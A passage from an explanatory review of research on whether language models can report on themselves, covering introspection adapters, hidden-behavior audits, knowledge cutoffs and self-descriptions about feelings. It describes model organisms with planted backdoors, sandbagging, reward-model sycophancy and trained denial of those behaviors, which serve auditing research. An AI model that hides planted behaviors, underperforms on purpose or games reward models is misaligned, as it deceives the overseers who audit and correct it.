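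Unlike the language models, these people had just made 100 choices and might have inferred their weights from those choices. The researchers therefore showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid according to how accurately they guessed that person's weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the people's own by an average of .17 for homes and .25 for movies. Observers who resembled the person in age, background and so on did no better than other observers, so people's advantage probably didn't come from theories about how people like them choose.

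Morris and colleagues conclude that people have some first-person knowledge of how they choose. But their observers judged by eye, and a regression on the same choices would have scored as more accurate than both the observers and the choosers, because its estimates were the ground truth. Plunkett and colleagues report no comparison with an observer who sees the model's choices, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would have been more accurate than even an observer judging by eye.

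### What the models may have recalled

None of these controls rules out a stored self-description. Training on thousands of examples of what characters buy may give a model a tendency to choose small condos for Macbeth and also cause it to store the fact that Macbeth likes small condos, just as language models already store many other facts about him.

Plunkett and colleagues accept this. They called their second round of fine-tuning "introspection training" because the prompts told the models to introspect, but they took no position on whether the models did. Two of the four researchers later wrote *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, which lists this experiment among those open to causal bypassing.

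A stored description would have to be quite detailed, given that no training example contained a preference weight or said what a character likes. But the model must have stored something equally detailed to choose correctly. It is unclear whether its reports use that same information or a second copy, since the correlations would look alike in both cases. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's parameters, so Plunkett and colleagues couldn't check inside the model. Atkinson and colleagues later investigated this in open models, after a replication with five sizes of Qwen3 in which only the largest began to report its planted preferences correctly.

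The test also can't show whether a model can observe a decision as it makes it, even if the model scores perfectly. The self-report question asks how the model weighted the attributes "while making your decision," but the model hasn't made a decision in that conversation, so its answer can only describe a lasting preference. As Singh and colleagues note, Plunkett and colleagues themselves say that the test concerns stable traits and not the computation behind any particular answer.

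### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again, this time on correct self-reports for 50 of the 100 settings, and tested them on settings that these examples did not cover. For instance, a model might be trained to correctly report its weights for condos and then be tested on its weights for vacations.

The researchers also tested the models on preferences they had not instilled. They had the models make choices in 100 new settings, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. A regression on 100 choices per character gave the weights the models were already using. The table shows how well the models' reports matched these weights before and after the training on accurate reports.

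| Preferences reported | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by fine-tuning | .54 | .74 | .50 | .75 |
| Already in the model, new settings | .46 | .71 | .40 | .70 |

The weights for vacations were drawn independently of the weights for condos, so seeing one set doesn't help a model guess the other. Since the improvement on planted preferences can't have come from new information about them, the models must already have contained more information about their preferences than their first reports conveyed. Perhaps they had been mixing in what a typical buyer would want, and the examples taught them to stop. The higher scores show what a model can do with training, which Singh and colleagues distinguish from what a model can do without it.

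Plunkett and colleagues say the trained models were about as accurate as people, whose best published correlation was around .80. The comparison is rough because the human figure is an average of each person's correlation, while the models' figure pools the weights from many settings. Also, about half the people in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute and could get a nearly perfect score just by naming it. Leaving them out, however, lowered the averages only to .75 and .82.

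The results for unplanted preferences are the most direct evidence on whether the models were only recalling descriptions from fine-tuning. The first round of fine-tuning contained nothing about Jean Valjean and cereal, so it can't have given the model a description of his tastes to repeat. Plunkett and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the models had learned something more general than how to report planted facts.

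But without random weights, common sense could again explain accurate reports. If a model believes that a poor man like Valjean would care about price, that belief can guide both its choices and its report. Atkinson and colleagues suggest this is why most of their Qwen3 models gave somewhat accurate reports before any fine-tuning. Training on accurate reports may simply have made the models better at turning such beliefs into numbers.

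If GPT-4o-mini, after the same training, predicted GPT-4o's cereal preferences as well as GPT-4o reported them, shared common sense would be enough to explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also tested the training only on choices between options with several attributes, so its effect on reports about other kinds of processing is unknown.

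## Teaching models to disclose planted behaviors

Plunkett and colleagues improved a model's reports of its preference weights by training it on accurate reports. Shenoy and colleagues extended this idea from one model to hundreds. They built an introspection adapter, a single add-on meant to make any fine-tuned version of a given model describe the behavior it learned in fine-tuning.

### How an introspection adapter is trained

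The method has seven steps:

1. Choose an original model (Llama-3.3-70B in most of the experiments) and make up several hundred behaviors, such as adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling or always recommending the cheapest home.
2. Instruct a model to show one of these behaviors, and keep only the replies that do.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on those replies, leaving out the instructions. A small adapter holds everything the copy learns.
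4. Write a first-person description of the behavior, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."
5. Train one more adapter, shared by all the copies, so that each copy gives its own description when asked a general question, such as whether it has any peculiarities.
6. Refine the shared adapter with preference training, which makes invented descriptions less likely.
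7. Attach the finished adapter to a model that played no part in the training, and ask it the same kind of question.

Shenoy and colleagues made 682 models this way, in eight categories of behavior. In step 5, training minimizes

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)],

where M is the original model, Δᵢ is the adapter that plants behavior i, A is the shared adapter, x is a question, y is the correct description, and E is the average over all models, questions and descriptions. The loss is zero if every model is certain to give its own description, and it grows as the descriptions become less likely. Training changes only A. Since A is the same for every model and the general questions give no hint of the behavior, only Δᵢ can determine which description is right. If the combined model answers correctly for a behavior it has never had to describe before, it must be getting the information from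 Δᵢ.

For the preference training, Shenoy and colleagues held back 10% of the behaviors from step 5. They collected the models' reports about these behaviors and had another model score each report's accuracy from 1 to 10. They then paired reports so that the better one scored at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points lower, and trained the adapter to favor the better one. Other pairs contrasted the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviors. This stage increased the share of correct reports, especially on AuditBench, the main test described below.

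A model might also disclose its behavior using cues that have little to do with self-knowledge. If the replies it was trained on say "I always pick the cheapest," it could simply repeat that sentence when asked about its behavior. Shenoy and colleagues therefore had another model rewrite such replies to remove the rule but keep the answer and the reasoning. For some other behaviors, they discarded any reply that mentioned the behavior. In the backdoor data, they included 1,000 ordinary replies to prompts with the wrong trigger, so that an odd phrase in a prompt wouldn't always be followed by odd behavior. Half of these prompts used triggers from other backdoors. They also mixed ordinary conversations into several datasets, because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces of its topic in a model's activations even on unrelated text.

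### Tests on models trained in other ways

The main test uses 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built to compare methods of finding hidden behaviors (*AuditBench*, 2026). Each model has one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, or praising everything Anthropic researchers show it. Half the models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrate it. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which an AI called PRISM-4 showed the behavior, and a prompt identifies the finished model as PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to confess, using two methods.

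A language model acting as an investigator questions each AuditBench model and makes ten guesses about its planted behavior. The investigation succeeds if any guess is right. With the introspection adapter as an extra tool, Shenoy and colleagues' investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses the model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, which has another model write many text openings for the target to continue. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the adapter's lead is only about 1 percentage point.

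These percentages measure how well an investigator does with ten guesses and a chance to follow up leads, not how accurate the self-reports are. For 50 of the 56 models, at least one of the many self-reports correctly described the behavior.

A correct report is weak evidence of self-knowledge for the half of the models that learned from documents, because they were trained on thousands of pages about what PRISM-4 does and need only recall them. The models trained on demonstrations provide a better test, because their data showed the behavior without describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the models trained on documents disclosed their behaviors more readily, even after training against disclosure.

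Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a reward-model sycophant, a model that had learned to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Over 100 questions, its answers disclosed 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers stated the goal that connects these habits, which is to get high scores from reward models, perhaps partly because each training description covered a single behavior. It is also unclear how many of the 16 were correct by chance, because the comparison was with the same model without the adapter. Testing a different model with the adapter would have been a better comparison, since it would show how often the adapter produces these descriptions when they are false.

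Nine other models had learned to answer encrypted harmful requests with encrypted harmful replies while behaving normally in plain text. Another program condensed each model's many reports into five guesses. These included the right behavior 57.8% of the time on average, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The correct guesses were that the model complied with requests it should refuse, but none mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had never learned to produce.

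### Size and variety

Larger models gave more accurate reports. On planted behaviors of the kinds used in training, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion.

An earlier version of the method shows that variety in the training data mattered too. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on thousands of small models but used only one question at a time. In one experiment, each model had been trained to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the user's message began with a certain code. The adapter was trained to make the models answer "What topic were you trained on?" without the code. In another, each model had been trained on 100 news stories based on a single headline and had to state that headline, which it had never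 seen. A judge scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). The table gives the average scores for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

| Adapter trained to report | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Both adapters did very well on the kind of fact they were trained on and were almost useless on the other kind. Goel and colleagues also tried to train an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic. It failed for all 100 test models, in each of five sizes and types of model. As with the backdoors described earlier, the behavior is easier to report than the trigger.

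Shenoy and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by training on a greater variety of behaviors. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rate of correct reports on familiar kinds of behavior rose from 20.5% with one category of training behavior to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then leveled off.

The choice of training categories also affected what the models tended to report. Seven-category adapters for the 70-billion-parameter Llama reported correctly on AuditBench 40.5% of the time when their training excluded harmless role-play, and an average of 25.6% when it included it. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that many harmless examples make the adapter less likely to predict a harmful behavior. This suggests that the reports depend partly on an expectation about what such models usually do, as well as on the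 model being questioned.

### Invented behaviors

That expectation can produce a confident answer when there is nothing to report. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false positives. When the adapter was attached to the original model, which has no planted behavior, the model often claimed behaviors from the training set. For two models that secretly underperform on certain tests (sandbagging), 33.0% of reports mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag. Even the sandbagging models' reports mostly copied the format of the training examples, with made-up passwords and subjects.

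Asking a model whether it has a particular behavior reduces the problem. After extra training on yes-or-no questions, models with an adapter answered such questions with more than 90% accuracy. But an auditor must already suspect a behavior to ask about it.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) measured the false reports in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They applied Shenoy and colleagues' adapter to eight fine-tuned versions of a Qwen3 model, seven with a hidden behavior and one without. They asked each version 100 questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five named the right behavior. The average hit rate was 39%, and 59% of all answers described a distinctive behavior that the model did not have.

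The results varied widely between similar models. The hit rate was 1.00 for a model that slipped French phrases into its English replies, and 0.00 for one that switched entirely to French when it saw a trigger. One reason may be that the adapter had been trained on the first behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the split of the training data and found both models with a perfect score in the training set, but they couldn't confirm that the released adapter used this split.

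Their own method trains a separate adapter for each model under audit, using the data that model learned from:

1. Record the model's activations as it reads its fine-tuning prompts, and again as it reads ordinary ones. The average difference is a vector that should represent the learned behavior.
2. Train an adapter that moves the model's activations toward this vector while it answers general questions about itself.
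3. Add a penalty that stops the model from performing the behavior, for example by answering in French, when it should be describing it in English.

The average hit rate rose to 0.66, and the share of invented behaviors fell to 29%. When human raters checked, the reduction in invented behaviors was smaller but remained.

These reports have the same weakness as reports of an injected concept, because a model pushed to think about French will tend to mention it. But Kutsyk and Zieliński show that the content isn't simply copied from the fine-tuning data. They trained adapters for five stages in the training of the model that learned to switch to French. The hit rate was at most 0.08 at the stages where the model had barely learned to respond to the trigger, and above 0.50 once it responded reliably, although the data were the same. So the reports depend on something the model has learned, but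 the researchers' vector extracts that information and the adapter's training keeps it active.

### Knowing and admitting

Training a model to disclose its behaviors can also raise its scores by making it more likely to answer honestly, without giving it any new access to itself. This matters for AuditBench because its models had learned to deny their behaviors.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, studied willingness to disclose almost in isolation. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answers a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the higher cost, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had one.

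They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of admissions that are true with the share of real objectives that the model admits, and has a maximum of 1. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted anything and scored 0. After the training, the model scored 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. When asked follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, compared with none before.

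The secret objective was in the prompt, so the model could read it while answering. The researchers counted an admission as correct if they had given the model an objective, whether or not the model had carried it out. The experiment therefore didn't test whether models have access to their learned habits. But it does show that training on 770 examples about trivia can make a model disclose what it would otherwise conceal. Some of the improvement from introspection adapters may likewise come from overcoming a habit of denying planted behaviors or giving bland answers about being helpful.

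### Self-knowledge or decoding

Suppose the adapter does supply more than willingness. It may bring out knowledge that the fine-tuned model already has about itself. Alternatively, the adapter may have learned to translate changes in a model's weights into English, much as an outside analyst might. Goel and colleagues point out that the arithmetic is the same either way, because the order in which adapters are added makes no difference:

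(M + A) + Δ = (M + Δ) + A.

We can describe the network M + A + Δ in two ways. Either M + A is an interpreter and Δ is what it interprets, or M + Δ is the fine-tuned model and A lets it describe itself. Both descriptions refer to the same network, so the answers are the same.

The main evidence for existing self-knowledge is how little the adapter needs to do. Shenoy and colleagues found that a minimal adapter on one layer of a Qwen3 model achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's score. Even adding the same vector for every input made correct reports 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. A constant vector can't contain a dictionary of weight changes, so the information must already be in the model in a form that it can nearly report.

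The researchers looked for the information directly in one model, which had learned to add safety warnings to every sentence. They used the logit lens, which shows what words a layer's activations would produce if they went straight to the output. When the model was asked about itself without the adapter, words related to hazards and protective gear appeared in its middle layers but faded before the final layer. With the adapter, they lasted to the final layer. But a model that has learned to mention safety gear everywhere may have such words in its activations regardless of the question.

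Another experiment tests the decoding explanation more directly. Shenoy and colleagues took an AuditBench model as the original and trained an adapter on copies of it with further planted behaviors. Every copy had the AuditBench behavior, so it wasn't part of any weight change the adapter had learned to describe. If the adapter only decoded those changes, the model should not report that behavior. But the model reported it 8% of the time for one behavior and 10% for another, compared with 22% and 26% when the behavior was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, the figure was 0%. This is some evidence for a more general ability, but it is weak because an adapter that invents many behaviors will occasionally name a real one.

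Other results fit decoding better. Kutsyk and Zieliński used the same data to retrain the model that inserts French phrases, but with a larger adapter that covered fewer layers. The hit rate with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Self-knowledge of the habit should not depend so heavily on technical settings, but a decoder that had learned one style of weight change could easily fail on another. Restoring the missing layers didn't help, so the cause was probably the new adapter's size or strength.

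An outside predictor can also identify changes in a model's behavior about as well as the model's own reports do. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, downloaded 213 adapters that members of the public had made for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. They measured whether each adapter had made its model more or less willing to comply with harmful requests, and trained introspection adapters to make the models report the change. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the fine-tuned model's activations as it processes the question. On Qwen models that neither had seen, the introspection adapter identified the direction of the change (safer, riskier or about the same) 71.6% of the time and the probe 66.4%. When the kinds of harmful request were also new, the accuracies fell to 47.0% and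 45.0%. The probe sometimes did better on Gemma models and on other measures.

The fine-tuned model's activations therefore contain information about the change, and a classifier can read it about as well as the model can report it. This result is not evidence of privileged access. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that introspection training has no clear practical advantage if accuracy is the only measure, though only the adapter can describe the change in words. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters achieve introspection in the strict sense.

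The results suggest that fine-tuning leaves a trace of the planted behavior in a model's activations, even when the behavior isn't active, and that an introspection adapter turns this trace into a sentence. If so, the report is grounded in the trace. Calling the report self-knowledge would also require showing that the trace produces the behavior, but none of these experiments removes either the trace or the behavior to see what happens to the other.

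### Is the planted behavior really there?

All these scores depend on the researchers knowing what each model does, but training a model to do something doesn't guarantee that it will. Shenoy and colleagues found that their models showed the planted behaviors at very uneven rates. Among the models meant to show a behavior only some of the time, some never showed it in tests. For these models, a description such as "I add made-up times" matches the training data but not the model's behavior. The researchers kept these models in the adapter's training set, and leaving them out made no clear difference. Keeping them helps anyone who wants to know what a model was trained on, but it also taught the adapter to report some habits that the models don't have.

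Sheshadri and colleagues checked their models more carefully, testing each one on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behavior. All 56 models showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama did. However, the researchers did not remove habits that Llama already had, so a model might truthfully report one of these and the report would be scored as an error.

A model can show a planted behavior at a high rate without having the intended bias, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) explain in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. (A model organism is a model with a planted behavior, built for research.) They trained models to favor a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. A model that gives this diagnosis to everyone would score perfectly on female patients. The researchers therefore also count how often the model gives the diagnosis when the patient's sex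 is different or not stated, and accept only models that give it often for women and rarely otherwise. In a self-report study, this second count would show whether "I over-diagnose arthritis in women" is true or whether "I over-diagnose arthritis" would be more accurate.

### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

Wang and colleagues also check whether the training changed the model in other ways, by comparing its general knowledge, chat quality, written reasoning and activations with those of the original. They found that AuditBench had reported the rate of the planted behavior but none of these comparisons. In another published collection, models trained to make a yes-or-no decision about buying a car kept 85.7% of the original's score for chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning. One of them gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. A self-report study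 would count that as a lack of self-knowledge, even though the training had probably just made the model unable to explain anything.

Preference training did less damage than ordinary fine-tuning on example replies. Wang and colleagues reduced the damage further by mixing the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained.

The model is fully trained at q = 1 and is the original model at q = 0. In one model with a bias about patients' age, biased answers were as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and became too rare only at 0.6 or below. As q fell, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

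How a behavior is planted can also affect how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same three habits, such as a preference for Italian food, with seven training methods, adjusting the training so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method. Tools that read a model's activations still did much better on some versions than on others. They often did worst when the researchers had blended the habit into the original model's preference training, which is closer to how a habit might arise by accident. The study didn't test self-reports, but an introspection adapter that depends on traces in the activations could have the same difficulty.

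It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the published scores. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that in AuditBench, fine-tuning on a narrow topic may leave an unusually clear trace, making reports look better than they would for natural behaviors. But when Wang and colleagues reanalyzed Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens recovered more about the planted habit in models that had kept more of their general ability. In the medical models that Wang's team trained, this relationship differed between biases. All these findings are correlations.

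The public models that Yoshida and colleagues studied avoid some of these doubts, because most of their makers weren't trying to change the models' safety. The researchers measured the changes afterwards, so the ground truth is what each model does rather than what someone meant it to do. The results are much weaker than those for planted behaviors. On new Qwen models and new kinds of harmful request, the standard adapter scored 47.0%, slightly below the 48.4% from always giving the most common answer in the training set. A redesigned adapter, which processes the original model's activations and the changes from fine-tuning separately, scored 56.3%.

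## Checking self-reports against the training data

In most experiments so far, researchers knew what they had added to a model by fine-tuning but not what it had been trained on before that, because most developers keep their training data private. The developers of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, have published their training text and copies of the models saved at many points during training. Researchers can use these records to look up whether a particular passage was in a model's training data, how recent the data are, and where the model's sentences about itself came from.

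Search tools make it practical to check self-reports against the training data. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a program that finds the parts of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It searches about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) in a few seconds. They warn that a match doesn't show that the matching document caused the answer.

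### "My knowledge ends in October 2023"

Many assistants will name the month their knowledge ends. In a 2024 paper called *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues compared claimed dates with what models had learned. As Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains, they collected successive versions of the same documents and measured how well each model predicted them. The point where a model's predictions start to get worse is its effective cutoff for that subject. This was often much earlier than the claimed cutoff, partly because even a recent copy of the web contains many outdated pages. The researchers could confirm this cause in OLMo's training data, but could not confirm it for private models.

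Later tests estimate a model's training cutoff by asking it questions, so they also work on models whose training data is private. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713 that were hard to answer before the events happened. They looked for the dates after which a model's answers suddenly got worse, and compared these with the cutoffs given by the developer and by the model itself.

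| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Last sudden drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

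Several unrelated models, including Grok-3, Amazon's Nova Pro and a DeepSeek model, wrongly gave September 2021 or October 2023 as their cutoff. These are the official cutoffs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the models may have learned them from text written by or about OpenAI's assistants. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* reports that OLMoTrace traced one model's wrong statement about its cutoff to examples in its fine-tuning data. All four Llama models in the test gave the date that Meta publishes, although their accuracy had dropped three to nine months before it. Both the Llama models and those that gave OpenAI's dates seem to be recalling a date they read, not estimating how far their knowledge extends.

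Even a well-informed model might have difficulty giving a single month as its cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers mean different things by a cutoff. Feedback collected later can add newer information. Pęzik and colleagues found that many models also had an earlier, smaller drop, and suggest that it marks the end of one phase of training. But at least 11 models from nine companies had such a drop in the second half of February 2023, so the questions or the news text available online may have caused it instead.

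The cutoff also depends on the subject. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as share prices and inflation rates. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on these facts fell to chance after mid-2021, two years earlier than on the news questions.

Qian and colleagues also asked the models about individual facts. One version of each question listed every possible value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value." To reduce lucky guesses, they counted only interest-rate decisions and facts that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's figure. GPT-5 chose "I do not know" for 46% of the facts from before its measured cutoff, but when asked only for the value, it chose correctly for 75% of these, compared with about 27% by chance. It chose "I do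 not know" for every fact from after the cutoff, and 33% of its choices of value were right.

GPT-5's claims are therefore informative about the date but much less so about individual facts. Some of its denials may be reasonable, because recognizing a number is easier than recalling it. A person who can't recall what Intel's shares closed at in January 2021 might still pick $55.51 from four options, as GPT-5 did.

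When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict each value, it claimed to know the outcome 39% of the time. That figure fell to 1% when they added an instruction to answer as if the date were just before the event. Accuracy stayed almost the same (76% and 75%), so the model made fewer claims to know the outcome without losing any knowledge.

### "I have seen this text"

A model might also output a claim that a particular passage was in its training data. The basis for such a claim is unclear, because training adjusts the weights without keeping a list of documents. The claim might be based on familiarity. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it is trained on, so a sentence that it predicts unusually well may have been in its data. Prediction is usually measured by the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens in the sentence, where p is the probability the model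 gave to each token. A low loss means that the model predicted the sentence well.

The difficulty is that some sentences are easy for any model. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, got around this by giving the same sentence to two models and looking up how often each had seen it. The study used 747 ordinary sentences from six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. For each sentence, Nik Khah calculated

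difference in loss = loss of OLMo-2 − loss of Pythia

difference in exposure = log(copies in OLMo-2's data + 1) − log(copies in Pythia's data + 1).

For example, one sentence from *Moby Dick* might appear 100 times in OLMo-2's data and 10 times in Pythia's, which gives a difference in exposure of about 2.2. If exposure matters, that sentence should be easier for OLMo-2, relative to Pythia, than a sentence that appears equally often in both datasets. Across many sentences, the difference in exposure should correlate negatively with the difference in difficulty.

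Among sentences from the same book, exposure explained less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference. The correlation was −0.084 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.065 for models with about 13 billion, and the second figure could easily be chance. Comparing only within books matters because one model may be better than the other at predicting Melville's style, whatever its exposure. When Nik Khah compared whole books, the correlation for the smaller models was −0.94, but it rests on six points and probably reflects such differences in style.

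The trace looks much stronger for famous lines, such as the openings of well-known novels, which had a median of about 1,200 copies in OLMo-2's data. A test based on a small OLMo-2 model's loss distinguished a real famous line from an altered version of another 83% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary sentences. But both models had seen the famous lines very often, so comparing the models can't separate the effect of exposure from that of whatever else makes a line famous.

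Nik Khah also compared each of 92 ordinary sentences with a copy in which a near-synonym replaced one word. The original was easier for the models at least 92% of the time. This advantage was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times in the training data, so it probably came from the author's better choice of word rather than from recognition. A model asked which of two versions it had read could likewise pick the right one because it was better worded.

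The study measured predictions and did not ask the models whether they had seen anything, but it suggests that familiarity gives a model of this size very little basis for an honest answer about an ordinary sentence. For a famous sentence, the model could correctly answer "yes", but so could anyone who knows that developers train models on the web. Larger models may have a better basis for answering. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, though not in the smaller ones, the preference for the original over the altered version grew with the number of copies when Nik Khah included the famous lines.

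A model's activations might also contain more information than its predictions do about whether it was trained on a text. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether a passage had been in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.78 for distinguishing passages from before a cutoff date from those after it. Some of that may come from later passages describing events absent from the training data. The scores were only about 0.55 and 0.61 for distinguishing conversations in a published fine-tuning dataset from similar ones left out of it.

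### "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings"

A published training corpus can show where a model learned to say that it has feelings. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced such sentences through the training of Pythia and OLMo 2. No record can show whether these sentences are true, because there is no agreed test for feelings in a machine.

A developer first trains a model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web (pretraining). The result is a base model, which continues text but has no fixed role as an assistant. The developer then trains it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and usually trains it further to favor the better of two answers (preference training).

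Šekrst wrote forty test items and finalized them before the main runs. Some are questions, such as "Are you conscious?", placed in different settings, and others measure how likely the model is to continue a sentence in a certain way. Šekrst gave items to 66 saved copies from pretraining, 34 of Pythia and 32 of OLMo 2. Šekrst also gave items to OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in its finished form. The models produced about 90,000 continuations in total.

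Šekrst also counted phrases in the training data. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | Pythia's pretraining data | Web-era pretraining data | Fine-tuning conversations | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

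The figures for web-era text come from Dolma v1.7, a dataset closely related to the one OLMo 2 was trained on. The preference data include both preferred and rejected answers, so a high count for a phrase there doesn't mean that the training favored it.

Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to pick up the standard denial during pretraining, since its data included conversations with chatbots, but it did not. One item compares six candidates for the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". At the end of the main pretraining run, "access" had 96% of the probability and "feelings" had 0.13%, roughly as one would expect from how people write about what they lack. After supervised fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens, "feelings" had 24.6%, nearly 200 times its earlier share.

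The size of the increase depends heavily on which copy is the starting point. From 147 billion tokens onward, the probability of "feelings" varied between 0.06% and 1.6%, so the increase could be anywhere from 15-fold to 400-fold. The jump is clear in every case, and it occurs between two adjacent stages whose data are known.

The next table shows OLMo 2 at the later stages. The percentages of denials and affirmations are averages over ten questions, most of them about inner life.

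| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model | Finished model, no chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to itself as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 5.2% |
| Denies when asked plainly | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% | 36.0% |
| Affirms when asked plainly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 32.4% |
| Denies after being told it has no inner life | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 48.8% |

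The base model already gives many denials, but its figures mean little by themselves because a program counted any continuation with a word like "no" or "don't" as a denial unless it also hedged. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer as an AI and to use the standard wording. Preference training then halved the remaining affirmations.

The last column shows the effect of the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is in a conversation. When Šekrst gave the finished model the same questions as plain text, it rarely called itself an AI, and its affirmations returned to about the base model's level. The trained self-description seems largely confined to the assistant's turn. Šekrst cautions that plain text is an unusual input for a chat model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The jump in "feelings" doesn't depend on the template, because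 Šekrst measured it on plain text at every stage.

The model's answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. The finished model answered no in 23 of 25 attempts when asked "Are you conscious?", but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with activities such as jogging through a park.

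### Reference and causation

Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence about a model's inner states only if it meets two conditions. The reference condition requires "I" to refer to the system producing the sentence. The causation condition, which is close to grounding, requires the reported state to have helped produce the report. For example, a recording of someone saying that it is raining may be clear and even true today, but it isn't evidence about today's weather, because today's weather didn't help produce it.

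The base models fail the reference condition. Of 42,500 continuations from the smaller Pythia model, 62 contained a first-person statement about being an AI, and Šekrst judged all of them accidental. OLMo 2's base model made such statements more often, but 74% of them came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot, which it could do by writing an AI character's lines without referring to itself.

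Šekrst accepts that "I" may well refer to the system in the finished model, and bases the argument on causation. People who compare answers in preference training can judge the wording but can't observe the model's states. If the model did have feelings and its denials were false, the training would not detect the mistake. Šekrst concludes that the causation condition has not been met, but does not claim to have shown that no state contributes to the answers. The same reasoning applies when a model says it is conscious, so neither "I am conscious" nor "I am not conscious" counts as evidence when these models say it.

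One could object that people also adjust their answers to what a questioner has just told them. Šekrst replies that someone in pain would not agree that they felt none, but concedes that no one has yet done the human comparison for consciousness.

The models are also much smaller than the assistants people use. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters, and the one Šekrst followed through fine-tuning had about 1 billion. A larger model might learn the same sentences and also have some state that affects when it uses them. Tracing that would require its developer to publish the training data from each stage.

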